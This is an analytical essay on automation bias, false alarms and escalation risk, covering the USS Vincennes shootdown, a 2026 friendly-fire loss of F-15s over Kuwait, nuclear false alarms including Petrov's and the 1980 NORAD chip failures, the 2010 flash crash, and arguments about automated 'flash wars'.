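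The airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code and a possible F-14, and another crew member tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large display in front of the captain.

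The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had read it on a separate indicator that received replies from a particular area. He had to move that area by hand to follow the target, but he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the indicator could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main system, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner.

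The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, kept announcing that the aircraft was losing height, although his console should have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out the shrinking range and been misunderstood, or might have confused range with altitude himself. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief.

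Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* relays a later explanation that puts more blame on the software. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight, and the computer gave the old number to an American jet descending far away. In this account, the captain asked about 4474 and received accurate information about that jet instead of the airliner. The Navy's timeline shows 4474 on a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the supposed F-14. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but the captain could still have asked about the old number. The airport's page is a weak source for the conversation, so this explanation is at most a possibility.

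### Neither over-trust nor simple distrust

The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no recommendation from the machine to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied accurate readings that people had to interpret. The crew accepted a misleading reading from one indicator, then misread or failed to consult correct data from the main system. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the main system alone.

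The large displays did not show altitude in real time, so the captain, Will Rogers, could have read it only on the smaller screens at individual consoles. He left those screens to operators who had more training with them, and he was mostly watching the gunboats. His chief air-defence adviser, who should have compared the reports of a descent with the machine's data, had such a screen directly in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt the people who made them. Both men relied on spoken reports instead of the machine's data.

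The conditions made comparison harder. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring another to bear threw books and equipment onto the floor. The coordinator was eventually shouting his reports. Another officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody seems to have followed up on the suggestion.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. He considered the aircraft's path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. This suggests that the available data permitted a better judgment, although the Sides crew had an easier task because their ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards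 them.

What the Vincennes crew expected also affected how they read the evidence. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the month before the accident, American ships in the area had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But ships chose which aircraft to challenge, so these figures are a poor guide to whether an unknown aircraft on a civilian airway was military. Oman's air traffic centre alone handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

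The crew took the airliner's silence as further evidence of hostile intent. They broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but some addressed an "Iranian F-14" and others an unidentified aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress channel. If he was listening, he could easily have concluded the warnings were for another aircraft.

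About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the possible threat nearly halfway through, about three minutes and 40 seconds before the decision. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles, but he waited. By the time the aircraft was ten miles away, he believed he had less than a minute left. Crowe noted that the long range of Aegis radar usually gives a crew more time to decide, but that it could not do so for Rogers this close to an airfield.

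The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist of CENTCOM thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any one report would have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer would still have been "assumed hostile". Both were reviewing the conduct of their own forces, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, but his argument matters because it implies that even a crew that read every screen correctly might have fired.

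### What the two services had in common

The Army and the Navy ran similar machines in different ways. Kahn and colleagues describe a Navy practice in which several trained sailors help to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment could malfunction. Army Patriot crews learned to trust their system, and automatic engagement was usually their default. Both practices led to fatal mistakes. The accidents don't show which practice is safer, because the conditions were so different and nobody has published how many correct decisions each produced.

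Under either practice, an aircraft that did not identify itself looked more dangerous. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply. Under the Navy manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Such a rule protects a crew against an attacker that stays silent, but it can also make the crew treat a broken transponder or an unanswered radio call as evidence of attack, even if they trust their machine no more than they should.

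Investigators mostly proposed specific remedies. The British recommended an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large displays and making the separate IFF indicator follow its target automatically. He also suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should imitate airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire. Several of these measures would have given crews better evidence without needing more time. The automatic indicator would have used more automation to prevent a human error.

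### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets, that all six crew members had ejected safely and that an investigation was under way. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that in September the Congressional Research Service still counted all three as friendly-fire losses.

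Later reports suggested that a pilot, rather than a missile battery, shot down the F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot might have misidentified and fired on all three aircraft. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), which relays that report, adds that investigators were also examining whether ground-based systems played a part. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), the Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on their highest alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar.

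None of these reports shows that automation contributed. They do not establish whether software suggested the hostile label, whether IFF failed or whether the pilot misunderstood ground control. The case supports the point about expectation, since the mistake happened during a real attack. It should not count as evidence of automation bias unless investigators find that a machine's advice misled someone. People also misidentify aircraft without such advice. Up in the Sky notes that American F-15s accidentally shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

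### From a mistaken shot to a wider war

None of these shootdowns led to a wider war. In 2003 and 2026 the shooters and the victims were allies, and neither had reason to suspect an attack. Kuwait acknowledged its mistake the same day, and CENTCOM's announcement thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support.

The Vincennes case is a harder test because the United States and Iran were already exchanging fire. Iran accused the Americans of shooting down the airliner deliberately. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Washington denied this, published most of its investigation and offered compensation to the families. It calls the American response an apology, while doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655* describes a note of deep regret without a formal apology. The two governments settled the matter in 1996.

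Iran's government publicly rejected the American explanation, so its restraint cannot have depended on believing it. A more plausible reason is that waiting did not endanger Iran's ability to respond later. The airliner was not the first target in a campaign against Iran's missiles or leaders, and Iran was about to begin a ceasefire with Iraq. Its leaders had weeks to decide how to respond to events that had taken seven minutes on an American ship. One case cannot show that other governments would be as patient, particularly if the aircraft had been a bomber and the government feared for its nuclear forces.

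The F-16 pilot in 2003 had no such interval. His warning receiver showed that a radar had targeted him, and he fired at the battery before learning whose it was. The battery's crew were allies using their radar for defence, but its signal reached him as a warning of attack.

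## Nuclear false alarms and what stopped them

Air-defence crews who believed a false label sometimes fired within a minute. Officers who received false nuclear warnings usually had more time, and none of those warnings led to a launch. The table compares five false alarms with a missile that India launched by accident.

| Case | What the machine reported | Time available | Grounds for doubt | How far the alarm travelled |
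|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | A massive missile attack | About 15 minutes | New radar; Soviet leader in New York | NORAD headquarters |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Up to 30 minutes | Satellites showed no launches | Missile and bomber crews on alert; fighters and the President's command aircraft in the air |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Changing numbers, from 2 to 2,020 | Under 15 minutes for submarine missiles | Sensors showed nothing; the numbers made no sense | Bomber engines running; a threat assessment conference |
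| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Five missiles | Up to 30 minutes | Too few missiles; unreliable new satellites | Petrov's superiors, perhaps the General Staff |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One missile resembling a Trident | About 10 minutes | Heading away from Russia; no launches from American silos | Disputed: a warning command centre or President Yeltsin |
| Indian missile, March 2022 | One missile, correctly | About 7 minutes | Probably that it flew alone | Pakistan's air-defence centre, at least |

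The evidence is best for the American cases of 1979 and 1980, because officials wrote memos at the time and many are now public. Most of what anyone knows about 1983 comes from interviews with one officer, and Russian witnesses contradict each other about 1995.

### Alarms in the American network

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising Moon and reported a Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9 per cent. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. A computer not programmed for such a late echo may match it with a recent pulse and place the object a few thousand kilometres away, which is probably what happened at Thule.

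Accounts differ on how seriously NORAD took the report. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its highest alert level, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, indicates that officers quickly understood the report was false. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's Roy Slemon called off the alert because he reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. Khrushchev's visit is well documented, but a popular website is weak evidence of Slemon's reasoning.

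On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed an attack involving 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos. The pattern looked convincing because Americans had designed it to simulate such a strike.

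According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on one of its warning computers when simulated data got into the live display, in a way that nobody could later reproduce. NORAD's commander wrote that he was not sure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the error. His staff had earlier asked for a separate test computer but were refused for lack of funds. The Archive's account corrects the usual story, repeated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

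Raw satellite data ended the alarm six minutes after the first response, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. By then, missile crews were on their highest alert and bomber crews had boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, though the President was not on board.

In the best-known story about the November alarm, an aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Kimball (2019) places the calls on 3 June 1980, which fits the second figure better because one display showed 2,020 missiles that night. Notes that Odom made at the time cast doubt on whether the calls happened at all, which matters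 because the story is the main evidence that an American false alarm came within a minute of reaching the President.

The June alarms had a different cause. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, so staff could check that the line was working. A cheap computer chip apparently replaced some of these zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from declassified papers and Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, which differ on some details.

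| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC may have called NORAD, which saw no launches |
| 02:27 | | SAC told bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
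| 02:39–02:40 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon called a routine conference; NORAD judged the information false |
| 02:49–02:51 | | The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference; the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54–02:57 | | NORAD formally answered "no" and the conference ended |

The officers had good evidence that the numbers were wrong. SAC and the Pentagon could see data directly from the sensors that detect submarine-launched missiles, and those sensors showed nothing. The claim that 220 missiles had already landed should have looked absurd to anyone in the undamaged Pentagon. Hart and Goldwater wrote that every command post was convinced the data were false, yet the Pentagon then called a more senior conference. They said this was to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds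 that explanation too generous and sees no good reason why the alarm did not end much earlier.

NORAD restored its computers to the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred on 6 June. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false numbers. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. SAC ended its own alert 13 minutes after the others had closed their conference.

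The suspected chip fault does not explain every false reading, because turning zeros into twos cannot produce the six missiles that one display showed on 6 June or the 9,000 that appeared for a few seconds on 28 May. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Petrov and the officers above him

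Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. The cause was probably sunlight reflected from clouds. Forden and colleagues place those clouds over a missile field in Montana. Soviet engineers had chosen a grazing angle of view so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up at that angle.

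Chatham House gives several reasons for Petrov's doubt. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. He knew the satellites were unreliable, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he thought such a rating was technically impossible in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

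The ground radars also showed nothing, which Physics Today lists among his reasons. At first this was hardly evidence, because the radars would not have detected a real attack until roughly halfway through the missiles' flight.

*How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, in The Conversation, says Petrov prevented a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. Chatham House, drawing on his interviews, says he did inform them and told them the alarm was false. His superiors reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Forden and colleagues infer that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled that people there seemed to be calling him for more information. His contribution was to advise, correctly and under great pressure, that the alarm should not be believed.

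If Petrov had confirmed the attack, several other people would still have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile. The General Staff and the political leadership might have issued a preliminary command, readying the forces to receive a launch order. In an interview published in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Podvig said the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. However, in a Washington Post report reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998), David Hoffman wrote that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning doctrine.

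The political context made the alarm more believable. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some leaders feared a Western first strike that year. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. If Petrov had confirmed the false attack, his report would have reached people already looking for signs of a real one, so his judgment probably reduced the danger even if he did not stop a launch by himself.

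### A research rocket and a real missile

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Forden and colleagues show why the crews might have taken the rocket for a Trident missile from an American submarine. The spent third stage followed the rocket at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage follows the missile. The fourth stage had the speed and height of a Trident under power, and the rocket dropped its nose cone at a similar point.

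The rocket was flying away from Russia, but across the path that American silo-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack, so an attack that began with a single missile was less implausible than it sounds. Satellites watching the American silos would have shown no launches, which probably persuaded Russian leaders that no such attack was coming. They had no similar check on submarine-launched Trident missiles. According to Forden and colleagues, the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, and a Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow in less time.

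Officers had personal reasons to pass the warning up. The designer of the President's nuclear briefcase told Hoffman that the radar operators feared punishment for a false alarm. They also remembered how a German teenager had embarrassed the air defence forces in 1987 by landing a small plane in Red Square. The operators reported an unidentified missile, and a general sent the alert higher rather than risk the blame for a disaster.

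The evidence that Russia came close to launching is poor, although EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, describes the incident under the words "Russia almost launches a nuclear attack". Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and its designer said the alert had reached all three men who carried one. Podvig, in the same interview, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that somebody staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at about three out of ten. Other witnesses disagree about whether any alert reached the missile forces. One American author believes officers told Yeltsin he had to launch, but most of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected describe a problem that officers sorted out quickly.

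Many of these witnesses also had something to gain. Yeltsin was fighting an embarrassing war in Chechnya and could benefit from a reminder of Russia's nuclear power. The commands that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and wanted to look useful. Officials who called the incident harmless were defending their own system against charges of incompetence.

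Pakistan's warning on 9 March 2022 was accurate. Its military said that it detected a missile over India at 6.43 pm and that the missile crashed seven minutes later near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later the Indian government blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force identified the weapon as a BrahMos cruise missile and dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

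A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was there. Pakistan needed to know whether anyone had meant to launch it, which no radar could establish. India did not tell Pakistan in time, and Pakistan later complained. Pakistani commanders have not fully explained their restraint, but a single missile could not have destroyed their ability to respond later, so they could wait to see where it landed before deciding what it meant.

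### What an automated assessor could use

Officers ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the warning displays with data from the satellites and radars, and software could make the same comparison. The sensors were working, and the errors arose in the computers between them and the displays. A program could have flagged the disagreement in seconds, whereas officers took 32 minutes to close the alarm of 3 June 1980. The program would need its own connection to the sensors, because one that relied on NORAD's messages would have received the same false missile counts.

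Automation might have helped even more in 1995. Norway's notice gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a range of dates. If someone had entered these in a database, software could have matched them with the radar track before the alert reached a general. The mistake began with a lost letter, which shows that human error, and not only machine error, can lead to a false alarm.

As Chatham House notes, a program can also easily take the size of an attack into account. A rule to distrust any attack of fewer than 50 missiles would have dismissed the five reported to Petrov. It would not have caught the false warning of 1,400 missiles in 1979, and an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with 49 missiles. In 1995, the Russians had reason to worry about a single missile. Petrov's reasoning about size had the same weakness, but he could weigh the number of missiles against everything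 else he knew.

Political context is harder to use, because someone has to decide what counts as relevant. A computer program could have taken into account Khrushchev's presence in New York only if its designers had thought to track his travel. In 1983 the KGB was already collecting signs of Western war preparations under a programme called RYaN, whose reports Chatham House describes as often inflated. By Bayes' rule, an assessor that used those reports to estimate the chance of an attack would have found the warning of five launches more credible than Petrov did.

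Designers can give a program a record of past faults and limit how confident it may be when conditions are poor. Petrov's distrust of the highest reliability rating was similar to such a limit, but he knew something that the designers had not built into the system. A new program would also have little record of its own errors. The Thule radar was new when it gave a false report with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent.

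Engineers could correct for each cause once they understood it. The Soviet Union added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, and NORAD changed the format of its message. An automated assessor would probably miss the next unfamiliar cause. People can miss it too, but they can reject a machine's warning before they know what is wrong with the machine. Podvig suggests that the 1980 checklists might have worked better with an option to distrust the display. Designers could give software a similar option, "unable to assess", but the software would still have to detect when to use it.

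### Luck or safeguards

In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to recover. Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and a safety measure can add another way to fail. The June alarms fit this description well, because the false warning came from a message meant to test the line. The attempt to reproduce the error may then have caused the second alarm.

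Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's idea to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought the alarms could have been much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also thought that officials learned too little because they blamed a chip or a tape for failures in the design of the whole system.

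Brown took the opposite view. He told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that, because people read the sensor data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Much of the record supports him. No American alarm reached the third conference, which would have brought in the President. SAC could reverse the steps it took, and in June 1980 NORAD did not launch fighters, though it had the previous November. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, went further, telling Hoffman that no leader would decide to launch because of a single missile and that even a warning of a massive attack might not be enough.

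The claim that the checks worked every time is harder to accept. On 3 June the Pacific Command's aircraft took off about ten minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. Three days later SAC started its bombers' engines because of a fault it already knew about. Khrushchev just happened to be in New York in 1960, and Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Chatham House quotes the scholar Benoît Pelopidas, who says that luck "seems to have constantly escaped the learning process" in nuclear policy. Still, the outcome may not have depended entirely on who was on duty, because the officers above Petrov might have caught another man's mistake.

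How well several checks stop a false alarm depends largely on whether they are independent. Suppose three people must each accept an alarm, and each would wrongly accept a false one one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three accept it once in a thousand. If a crisis raises each person's chance of accepting it to one in two, all three accept it once in eight, even if they still decide separately. Sagan's warning about political tension is, in effect, that a crisis weakens every check at once.

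The false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1995 provide little evidence about that danger, because none happened at the height of a crisis. Petrov's case is a better test, as are the false warnings that the National Security Archive says occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. All of them ended safely, which is some evidence that the checks work, but there are too few cases to show that the checks would hold in the next crisis.

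### The alarms that left no record

Five false alarms without a war are a very small sample. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of all five ending peacefully would still have been about one in twenty. By the same standard, even fifty false alarms without a war would not rule out a risk of nearly 6 per cent per alarm.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. In 100 hypothetical worlds with five serious false alarms each, about 95 would avoid nuclear war if each alarm had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and about 33 would if the chance were 20 per cent. Historians in any of those peaceful worlds would find the same record as historians in ours.

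An outside observer could still treat a peaceful history as evidence of lower risk, since such a history is about three times as likely if the risk is 1 per cent as if it is 20 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether people who could not have observed a nuclear war may draw the same inference. This problem applies only partly here, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They might never learn that it began with a false alarm, because the warning centre and its logs could be gone and each government would have a strong motive to insist that the other had attacked first.

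How far the alarms went up the chain of command may be better evidence than the fact that none caused a war. If the early checks often failed, historians should find several alarms that led a President to decide whether to launch. Yeltsin's is the only one of these five that might qualify, and it is doubtful. This favours Brown's side of the argument if the record is reasonably complete.

The record has large gaps, however. The public did not hear of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s. NORAD said its computers produced false data two or three times a year, but it did not record these incidents before June 1980. China, India and Pakistan have published far less about their warning systems than the United States has. Some of the missing alarms may have been serious, but many were probably too routine for anyone to record. RAND found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently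 to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

The American documents also mostly show how one side checked its own warnings. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and start one of their own. One official said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

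## When rival automated systems react to each other

The fourth premise of the case against automation is that two opposed automated systems can escalate in response to each other without people in between who could stop the process. If Soviet duty officers had seen American bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980, by contrast, they would have had to recognise an alert, report it and wait for someone to decide whether to begin a Soviet alert. Any of those people could have stopped the process. Nobody has documented a clash between two states' automated systems, so much of the argument rests on an accident in the American financial markets.

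### The flash crash

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the crash of 6 May 2010. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on a personal blog, reprints most of the executive summary of their report. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

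Share indices had already fallen by more than 4 per cent that day, mostly on worries about European debt, and standing orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company mixed manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

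High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so once they had about 3,300 they began to sell too. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the four minutes from 2:41, and the rising volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Then, with few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders sold contracts back and forth to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

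At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who ran the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

In simplified form, the algorithm sold 9% as many contracts each minute as the whole market had traded the minute before. This loop sped up its sales only if the market traded more than about 11 contracts for each one the algorithm sold. The high-frequency traders supplied that volume by trading with one another. Under the algorithm's rule, high volume counted as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but there were hardly any buyers left.

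The fund's selling alone can't explain the collapse. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, in the six minutes or so after the pause, yet prices rose because buyers had come back.

Pauses did not always help. In the stock market, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Some firms then withdrew altogether, which left sellers of certain shares with no real buyers, and a few trades went through at a penny. The exchange had stopped everyone at once, but each firm that withdrew on its own left sellers with one fewer buyer. Unlike a missile strike, the trades could be reversed, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme ones, more than 20,000 in all.

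Neither the algorithm nor the high-frequency traders' programs had to malfunction. Mother Jones (2010) relays the New York Times's reading that the regulators found no market manipulation, only a firm trying to hedge its investments. But a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he meant to cancel. American authorities said he had contributed to the imbalance that day, though how much is disputed.

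### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described how a flash war might become possible. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s. He thinks such automatic control could spread along a whole front over several decades, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to each other. Commanders could change the drones' general instructions but could not intervene in each exchange.

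Armed forces might let machines make decisions even if they disliked doing so. Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, asking how the United States would respond if a competitor handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. If the slower side usually loses, each side has a reason to speed up because the other might do the same.

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that a government may be unable to predict when its own weapons will fire first. A perfectly predictable system would be easy for an adaptable enemy to beat, so designers have to leave in some unpredictability. Experience might not help much, because each side keeps replacing its systems, and lessons from how two old systems interacted may not apply to their successors.

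The goal that designers give a system could also lead to escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics, compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Software built to win a battle may escalate for the same reason, even though the result is a larger war that neither government wanted.

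Scharre's argument requires only that the two sides' systems act fast and react to each other, while the other two arguments depend on how designers build the software. A ship's defences that follow simple, fixed rules could therefore take part in the kind of flash war Scharre describes. Large language models might behave quite differently. After a wargame with AI players, League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what makes them escalate.

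The Center's article overstates the market evidence. It reports a fall of over 9 per cent in five minutes, but the regulators describe a sudden fall of 5 to 6 per cent after a 4 per cent loss earlier that day. The article also calls high-frequency algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash. The regulators' summary gives them a large role, but it begins with the fund's sale and emphasises the disappearance of buyers.

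### When an exchange grows

The argument depends on two quantities that a simple model can separate. Let g be the factor by which the intensity of the fighting changes from one exchange to the next, and n the number of exchanges before anyone can intervene. Then

intensity after n exchanges = starting intensity × gⁿ

If g is greater than 1, the clash grows, and if it is less than 1, it dies out. Speed affects only n, which is the time people need to intervene divided by the time between exchanges. The table shows how much the fighting grows before a person who needs one minute can act. (A value below 1 means that it has shrunk.)

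| Time between exchanges | Exchanges in one minute | g = 0.9 | g = 1.05 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 0.002 | 19 | about 56,000 |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each exchange multiplies the intensity of the fighting by a factor g of 1.2, slowing the exchanges from one every second to one every ten seconds cuts the growth during the minute a person needs to respond from a factor of about 56,000 to a factor of about three. Halving the time the person needs would help less, since thirty one-second exchanges still multiply the intensity by about 237. If g is below 1, speed is harmless or even useful, because the fighting dies out sooner. The claim that faster systems will escalate therefore requires evidence that g is above 1, and the flash crash cannot provide that evidence for weapons.

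In most kinds of fighting, the weapons would run out before attacks could grow 56,000-fold. If each side has 1,000 drones, launches one in the first exchange and sends 20 per cent more in each exchange after that, it will launch its last drone in the thirtieth exchange, half a minute into the fight. Finite stocks limit the damage, but half a minute is too little time for the commander to prevent it.

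Travel time matters more for weapons than for market orders, which reach the exchange in a tiny fraction of a second. A drone may have to fly for several minutes, which lengthens the time between strikes if each side waits to be hit before it responds. A side that responds when it detects the launch can keep that time short even if the weapon is slow.

The model also assumes that each side's response gives the other a reason to act, and often it doesn't. Two batteries that fire only at incoming missiles will never start fighting each other, because neither launches anything the other is built to shoot at. The loop can begin when one side's defensive act looks like an attack, as a US Army Patriot battery's radar signal did to an American F-16 pilot, who fired at the battery in 2003. If the aircraft had been programmed to fire automatically at the source of such a signal, and the battery to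 fire back at anything that attacked its radar, the two could have exchanged fire without either crew deciding to.

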